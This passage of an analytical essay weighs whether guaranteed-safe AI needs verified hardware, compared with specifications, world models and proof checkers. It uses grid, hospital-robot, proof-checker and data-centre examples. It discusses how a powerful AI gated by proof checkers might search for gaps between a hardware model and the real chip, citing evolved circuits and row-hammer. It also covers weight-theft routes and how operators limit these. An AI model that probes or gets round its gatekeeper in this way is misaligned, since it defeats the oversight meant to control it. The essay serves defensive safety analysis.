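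These proofs establish much less than seL4's, so the 900-fold difference in length does not mean a 900-fold difference in assurance. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes, while the new proofs show only that a test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover only 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A function that no test program calls could still crash, and a library could return the wrong answer if the test did not check for it.

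Claude also produced a stronger result for one component, a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format. That standard was a specification other people had already written and used, which most programs lack.

Because the proofs cover compiled code, a compiler bug cannot undermine them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar result for x86, the instruction set that most PCs and servers use and one that is harder to model than RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 proved a property of a complete Linux process from beginning to end. Work like this leaves the instruction-set model and the chip as a larger share of what users must trust. It does not make the chip more likely to fail, so the case for putting effort into the chip grows only if the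 easier software work is already done.

Verifying chips is taking less work too. Hickey, for example, went from application code to a chip design in five weeks, although the proofs covered less than a third of the processor's stored state. RAND, an American policy research institute, conceived and funded *High Voltage*, a joint project of Galois and the company Math, Inc. Galois aims to use it to cut the work of verifying software roughly two-hundredfold, from person-years to person-days, but has not yet done so.

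Donaldson expects AI to help most with writing proofs and repairing them after the code changes, because a proof checker can reject bad attempts. Donaldson is less hopeful about tools that automatically search every state a system can reach, since a language model cannot reduce the number of states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the company Runtime Verification, report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, most of the difficulty lies in specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

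The remaining link is the verifier, and the Lean and Rocq bugs of 2026 show that *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) was too optimistic about the checkers people use. Kleppmann argued that AI could safely hallucinate while writing proofs, since a small, verified checker would make it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted. That may hold for a smaller checker, which AI also makes easier to verify.

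In the grid example, suppose AI raises k for hardware from 2 to 20 and leaves k for the world model at 0.05. Hardware is then the better first investment, even with the lower estimate of its risk, but only for about £70,000, which removes three quarters of that risk. After that, the world model is the better investment again. Cheap proofs make it sensible to verify more links early, and the operator's remaining risk then comes almost entirely from the links that proofs do not make cheaper to fix.

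Partial verification can also be worthwhile. Tolmach and Klaus discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that the exercise did not show that the code was correct. If much of the benefit comes from bugs found along the way, the first part of a verification budget may achieve more than the last.

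The same money could pay for testing. A student at Imperial built a tool that generated random programs for graphics processors, and it found more than 50 bugs in their compilers. A later project by Donaldson found bugs in every combination of graphics processor and driver it tested. A few months of fuzzing can therefore have a high k on a link that nobody has tested thoroughly. But fuzzing cannot show that no bugs remain, which matters more when an attacker will look for them.

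The software that runs AI models may be an unusually good target for proof. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL have started Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to verify it. A language model calculates its next token, or piece of text, as an exact function of its weights and the preceding text, and that function can serve as the specification. Real systems take shortcuts, such as reusing earlier calculations when two requests begin with the same words. The team must show that these shortcuts give the same result as the function. One customer's data could also leak to another on a shared chip. A successful proof would remove such errors, but would not establish that the model's answers are safe.

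### An offline proof checker

How the links rank depends heavily on what is being guaranteed. For example, a computer that only checks mathematical proofs needs no world model, because theorems aren't about the physical world.

For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a Lean proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks, producing about six billion tokens. Lean accepted the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. That comparison removed most of the specification risk, because mathematicians had already agreed on the statement. The project also ran the proof through a second Lean kernel.

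The remaining risks are a bug in both kernels and a hardware error. Suppose the two kernels together have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bad proof. The earlier unfavourable estimate for a defective machine was one in 10,000, and a second independent machine lowers it to one in 100 million. Rerunning the check on an existing proof takes a few hours of computing, so a verified processor would remove almost no further risk. The next funding should go to a smaller or verified checker.

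The ranking changes when there is no agreed statement to compare with. About one in 26 statements in *Formal Conjectures* turned out to be mistranslated, a far higher rate than for any other risk here. A mathematician using AI to prove a new conjecture should first pay people to read the statement.

Verifying hardware could reduce risk most when the checker is built into a sealed device, such as a lock that opens only for a valid proof. The owner cannot rerun the check on another machine before the lock opens. If the checker is also tiny and verified, the chip may be the largest remaining risk.

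### A robot among people

The specification for a robot that carries goods through a crowded hospital might forbid it from hitting anyone at more than a certain speed. A proof that the robot meets this specification has to rely on assumptions about how quickly people change direction, how well the wheels grip a wet floor and how far the sensors can see.

Suppose the world model has a 5% chance of a harmful failure in a year, and its k is again 0.05. The hardware has a risk of 0.0005 and a k of 2. The starting rates are then 0.0025 for the world model and 0.001 for the hardware, so the manufacturer should improve the model first. The 5% is a guess, but it is not obviously too high. In Ishii's driving study, the model's assumptions failed in 16% to 23% of short stretches, though few of those failures would have injured anyone.

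The ranking reverses if the hardware risk is above 0.00125 or the world-model risk drops below 0.02. The manufacturer might lower the world-model risk that far by making the robot slow, without predicting people's movements any better. The safety of a robot that moves at walking pace and stops within 10 centimetres depends much less on predicting where a patient will be two seconds later.

The value of hardware work depends on how the manufacturer limits the robot's speed. If the motors are too weak to exceed the limit, a chip error cannot do much harm either, so both risks fall. If software imposes the limit on powerful motors, safety depends more than before on the chip running that software. A separate emergency stop with its own sensor and processor would probably be a better purchase than a proof of the main processor, because it also protects against defects and some modelling errors.

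### A data centre facing a state attacker

The case for hardware work is strongest for a data centre holding a valuable AI model that a foreign state wants to steal. The safety claim in this case can be narrow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified network equipment that guarantees a limit on how much data a machine, program or AI agent can send out. If the model's weights occupy a terabyte and the limit is one gigabyte a day, stealing them through the network would take a thousand days.

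A limit on bytes is easy to specify, and the world model mainly has to cover a network port. The specification and world model are therefore much less likely to fail than those for a hospital, but they could still fail if the weights left on a stolen disk or by a route that nobody modelled.

Since the attacker is a state that can choose its route, the operator should compare what each route would cost the attacker. In this invented example, the operator first requires two people to approve any access to the weights, screens staff more closely, and verifies the network software.

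| Route | Cost at first | Cost after these measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bribing staff | £1 million | £50 million |
| Exploiting a bug in the network software | £3 million | £60 million |
| Hiding a back door in the network chip | £30 million | £30 million |

At first, securing the chip doesn't raise the cost of an attack, because bribery costs a thirtieth as much as attacking the chip. Once the other measures are in place, the chip is the cheapest route, and securing it can raise the cost of an attack from £30 million to £50 million. If the state controls the factory that makes the chip, a back door might cost only £500,000, which would make the chip the weakest link from the start.

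A proof of the chip's design would not expose a back door that the factory adds later, so the operator also needs inspections, control of the supply chain, or two chips, made in rival countries, that must both approve each transfer.

A state could also exploit errors in the tools that check chip designs. Donaldson's group fuzzed commercial programs that manufacturers use to confirm that a circuit matches a higher-level description, and found that the programs sometimes accepted circuits that did not match. The vendors have fixed the errors. Donaldson is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools are dangerous in practice. His doubt is reasonable for bugs that cause harm by accident, but a state could search for one deliberately.

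RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* recommends a design that extends from the overall concept down to the circuits. The design uses formal methods for critical components, limits features and connectivity, keeps the software fixed and restricts physical access. These restrictions also make proofs easier, because a device with few functions needs a shorter specification and fixed software spares engineers from repeatedly repairing the proofs. RAND considers such data centres feasible with existing technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, since the restrictions make them unsuitable for most customers.

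Hardware also matters when an operator has to convince outsiders. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, discusses how a company could prove claims about its use of AI while keeping its data private. Cryptographic proofs could in theory support some of these claims without special hardware, but the paper calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. It concludes that a system for proving such claims is hard to make secure enough unless its security properties rest on the hardware. If cryptographic proofs became a thousand times cheaper, a customer could check a claimed calculation without trusting the chip that performed it, and verified hardware would matter less for that purpose. It would still help prevent theft, because a proof that a calculation was correct does not show that the chip kept the weights secret.

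## The case for and against insisting on verified hardware

The data-centre operator had good reason to close the easier routes of attack before securing the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro would take that choice away from individual operators. They want a global industry standard under which powerful hardware runs only software that carries a proof that it meets its specification.

### What the proponents want

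They call hardware provably compliant if a "provable contract" governs it, meaning that secure hardware checks each action against a formal specification before the device acts. Without a proof of safety, a drone would not take off and a GPU would not run a program. They would apply these contracts first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the GPUs that run advanced AI, the factories that make those GPUs and their supply chains.

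A proof that a chip's design implements its instruction set would meet only part of this demand, because an intruder could still open the case and alter the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore also want proofs that a device would detect every physically possible attack. Such a device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields, and erase its cryptographic keys at any sign of tampering. They recognise that an attacker who cannot corrupt the grid's gatekeeper might then disable it by setting off its sensors.

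In his talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark describes the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for less. They call specifications that reach down to the physical level a "complementary" approach, valuable because attackers have broken some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. Engineers would start with fairly simple modules, such as sensors, memory and microprocessors, each with a physics-based proof, and combine them into larger verified systems. But the definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires only a world model, a specification and a verifier, so someone can accept the programme without insisting on verified hardware.

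People also use "hardware verification" to mean chips that check how they are being used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this sense when it argues that without hardware-level verification, other safeguards "rest on an unverifiable foundation". Whether a chip can check its use is independent of whether its design is free of faults.

### An adversary that looks for gaps

The main argument for insisting on verified hardware is that an adversary could exploit errors in a model of the hardware. In online comments, Omohundro argues that the accuracy such a model needs depends on the adversary. A rough model is often enough against a typical person, but a powerful AI would look for places where the model differs from the device. For example, engineers know how often steel beams fail, but their calculation relies on the failures being random. It no longer holds if an adversary can alter how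 a factory makes the beams.

Chip designers follow rules that normally keep a chip's physics from disturbing its digital logic, but row-hammer breaks this separation. Omohundro proposes a formal model of the electrical effects, which AI could use to find every dangerous pattern of memory access and rewrite programs to avoid them. If this worked, it would protect the many vulnerable memory chips already in use.

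Attackers can also exploit flaws in a chip's design. In the discussion below *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro cites Sinkclose, a flaw that he says affects all AMD chips back to 2006. It lets an intruder who already controls the operating system take over a more privileged processor mode and install malware that can be so hard to remove that, in a phrase he quotes, "You basically have to throw your computer away." The flaw is more useful for staying hidden than for breaking in. A design proof would have ruled it out only if the specification prohibited the operating system from gaining control of that mode.

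An optimiser can exploit a chip's physics without understanding it. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 logic cells of an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock, although each cell reacted tens of thousands of times faster than the tones changed. The algorithm loaded each of 50 configurations onto the real chip, scored it for five seconds, and bred the next 50 mainly from the best. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

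Thompson then held cells at fixed values to find out which ones mattered. The circuit used only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggests they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. In a digital model, where cells affect one another only through their connections, those cells would have had no effect.

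This is good evidence that optimisation can find effects a model leaves out, but the algorithm had advantages an AI facing a gatekeeper would lack. It could rewire the chip directly, and it had about 250,000 scored trials over 5,000 generations. An AI that submits one proposal every five minutes would need more than two years to match that. The AI could practise on another copy of the chip, though the results might not carry over. When Thompson moved the circuits to another part of the same chip, the best one's score fell by about 7%, while a different circuit from the same population scored within 0.1% of perfect. An operator can deny an AI most of these advantages by never letting it configure the gatekeeper's chip or run programs on it.

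Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They conclude that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. But engineers usually know only that nobody has found a proof, and one may still exist. They can't settle the question by checking every memory state one at a time, because even a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² of them. The theorem also applies to a description of the computer, so it cannot rule out behaviour that the description omits.

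### Shared chips, clear specifications and cheap proofs

Proponents can add that several safeguards may depend on the same chip. Suppose the gatekeeper runs three proof checkers, each with an independent 1% chance of accepting a given bad proof, so that all three would accept it one time in a million. If they run on the same model of processor, and an attacker has a one-in-100,000 chance of exploiting a flaw in it, the processor contributes ten times as much risk as the checkers.

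This is a strong reason to worry about shared hardware, but it supports buying three different makes of processor as much as verifying one. It also applies only to the parts of the chain that run on a machine. A chip flaw can corrupt the verifier's answer, but it doesn't affect whether the frequency band protects hospitals.

Chips are also a practical target for proof because their instruction sets are unusually clear specifications. Omohundro argues that engineers can design a system to be easy to verify, so nobody needs a method that can verify every possible program. He is replying to critics, who sometimes object that no such method exists. His argument is convincing for digital logic, but a specification for resistance to tampering is harder to write because it has to define what an attacker may do.

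AI is making it much easier to prove things about digital designs, as Hickey's five-week chip project suggests. Goldhaber and Omohundro imagine chipmakers using AI to produce provably correct and secure chips for every function. In the comments, one reader estimates that this would take at least a five- to ten-year Manhattan Project, even with powerful AI. Omohundro replies that AI would do most of the work. Another reader accepts this but still worries about replacing so much physical infrastructure.

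A bet in the same discussion concerns proofs about physical objects. One of the 14 projects that Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds doubted that it would succeed and called it a "beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". A co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* bet $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000 that it would. The co-author wins if someone verifies a design and makes at least three copies by the end of 2026, and experts then try and fail to pick the lock by the end of 2027. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for the co-author if the chance of success is above one in eleven, or about 9%. The co-author had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months, but saw none and later put the chance of success below 10%.

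Readers also asked what would count as picking the lock. One suggested an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its shape. Omohundro answered that any security proof holds only against a specified class of attackers. Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone must still decide which attackers belong in that class.

### Objections and replies

Critics point out that the specification and world model are more likely to fail than the hardware. In the *Provably Safe AI* discussion, Hatfield-Dodds argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the people around it, and invites readers to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that partial successes, such as verified sensors and remote kill switches, are useful even if the more ambitious plans fail. That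 is a good reason to fund some hardware work, but it does not show that every safety guarantee needs verified hardware. Attackers will also ignore the chip if they have an easier route.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, turns the weakness of specifications into an argument for hardware. Let O be whether an action is really harmful and I the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about harm in bits, and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young argues that for any ambiguous concept:

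I(O; I) < H(O)

If half of all actions are harmful, the uncertainty about whether a given action is harmful, H(O), is 1 bit. A specification that misjudges 10% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones removes only about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty. Young therefore proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which, like a circuit breaker, would work whatever the machine's software did.

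The strict inequality depends on Young's assumption that no specification can settle every case. Without that assumption, I(O; I) can equal H(O), because a specification that classified every case correctly would remove all the uncertainty. The assumption is plausible for harm, but the argument supports simple physical limits more than proofs about processors. For example, a grid operator could fit an interlock with no processor that physically prevents more than two circuit breakers from opening at once.

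Another objection is that a correct design can still produce a defective chip. Tegmark and Omohundro anticipate this by asking for proofs that cover physics as well as logic. But those proofs also depend on measurements. Omohundro explains that engineers base their models on both fundamental physics and experiments, and that purely experimental guarantees hold only if the tests match the conditions of use. To be 95% confident that a chip errs less than once in a million operations, engineers need about three million error-free tests. That guarantee no longer holds if an attacker heats the chip beyond the tested range. Thompson's circuit worked across the 10-degree range in which it evolved, but made errors at 23.5°C and 43°C. So even with a physics-based proof, chips still need testing, redundancy and protection against tampering.

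Critics may also suspect that researchers choose hardware because it is easy to prove things about, regardless of how much of the risk it accounts for. The co-author's disappointment over the lock fits this suspicion, as does ARIA's decision to fund verified software and hardware after cancelling its round for applications such as grid controllers. Proponents can reply that working on a tractable problem often achieves more, and that their plans cover more than chips. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list begins with better ways to write specifications and includes formal models of mechanical engineering. The suspicion is justified when a funder counts finished proofs as progress without asking how much risk they removed.

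Supporters of formal methods disagree about how much to rely on proofs. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* treats verification as one layer of defence among several, because attackers can still use side channels or errors in the specification, and criticises earlier position papers for taking the opposite view. According to the same essay, Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than rely fully on layered defences. In a comment on *Provably safe AI*, one of the 2023 paper's authors likewise wants "an absolute foundation of trust". Any unverified chip is a serious defect if verification has to be that foundation, whereas an operator who treats verification as one layer can weigh its cost against other protections.

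### Three strengths of the demand

Someone who wants assurance about hardware could verify every chip, verify only the small chip that runs the proof checker or gatekeeper, or state the hardware assumptions and use tests and redundancy to limit how often those assumptions fail.

Verifying every chip makes the most sense for controlling who can run AI at all. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that anyone can download an open model and run it on any hardware they can get. If GPUs were required to refuse programs without a safety proof, anyone with a GPU that runs any program could get around the rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that older chips will stay in use for years with limited guarantees or none, so the transition would be slow.

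Insisting on verified hardware is excessive for the power grid, because a faulty GPU cannot approve its own proposals. Omohundro himself says people do not need to understand or constrain a complex AI if it must supply a proof with each action.

The arguments better support verifying only the checking chip. The chip is a natural target for an adversary, has a clear specification, and can be small enough to prove correct. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends a similar component to enforce rules on how people use AI chips. Its open-source "guarantee processor" could be a separate chip or part of a larger one, and could extend existing security designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Some processors already inside AI accelerators might do the job after a firmware update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds physical and cryptographic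 protection, which a design proof cannot replace. RAND likewise reserves formal methods for the components that need high assurance.

Stating and testing the assumptions about the hardware is enough when the main danger is accidental failure. Two machines of different makes, error-correcting memory and regular tests protect against defects that no design proof would catch. This approach is weaker against a determined attacker, because an error rate measured under normal conditions is a poor guide to the errors an attacker could cause. The operator can limit that danger by keeping other people's programs off the machines and locking the room.

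| Demand | Strongest argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verify every chip | One unverified chip could run a forbidden program | Huge cost, and old chips stay in use |
| Verify the checking chip | An attacker could use it to approve a harmful action | Physical faults and tampering remain |
| State and test the assumptions | Covers defects that design proofs miss | Tests under normal conditions say little about attacks |

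The grid operator should start by stating and testing the assumptions, which costs little and is also required by the other two approaches. A verified checking chip becomes worthwhile when the operator faces a capable attacker and has already closed the easier routes of attack, or when many operators can share the chip's cost.

### When a precise number misleads

Engineers may be able to bound the hardware risk far more precisely than the world-model risk. Critics can call this misplaced precision, but whether it does harm depends on how people use the bound.

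Suppose the engineers know only that the world-model risk is between 0.005 and 0.02 a year. They have already shown that the hardware risk is at most 0.0001 a year, and they then prove that it is at most 0.0000137. The upper limit on the combined risk falls from 0.0201 to 0.0200137, which would not change any decision. The extra precision would be a waste if it cost a million pounds, though it does no harm if it came free with the chip. As Ammann argues about world models, a safety claim has to be accurate but need not be exact.

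Knowing the hardware's error rate precisely is useful when small risks add up. An error rate of one in a million checks gives the grid's gatekeeper about a 10% chance of at least one error in a year. To keep that chance below 0.0001, the rate has to be below about one in a billion. A precise figure can also settle whether a second machine is worth its price. A bound tighter than the grid needs could still matter if the same chip is later used to run an offline proof checker, which has no world model.

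A precise number misleads people who forget the assumptions behind it. For example, the tiny failure probability calculated earlier for two machines holds only if the machines fail independently.

Verified hardware can also make people careless. Suppose a verified chip removes a hardware risk of 0.0001, and the reassured operator switches off a monitor that had been catching half of the world model's harmful errors. The world-model risk doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, an increase a hundred times as large as the risk the chip removed. This is the most serious form of the objection, because better hardware has made the grid less safe.

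In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson accuses advocates of promising failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world, and considers rough estimates more reasonable. Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed-safe AI does not depend on a 0% failure rate, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. The reply fairly describes the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, but it is a less convincing defence of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that their hardware would make a violation "provably physically impossible".

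The operator should also say which figures are proven limits and which are estimates. Adding a proven limit on hardware risk to an estimate of world-model risk gives only an estimate. A certificate for the grid could list the hardware risk as "at most 0.0001 a year, random faults only" and the world-model risk as "about 0.01 a year, estimated from ordinary weather". A reader could then see that neither figure covers an attack during a heatwave.
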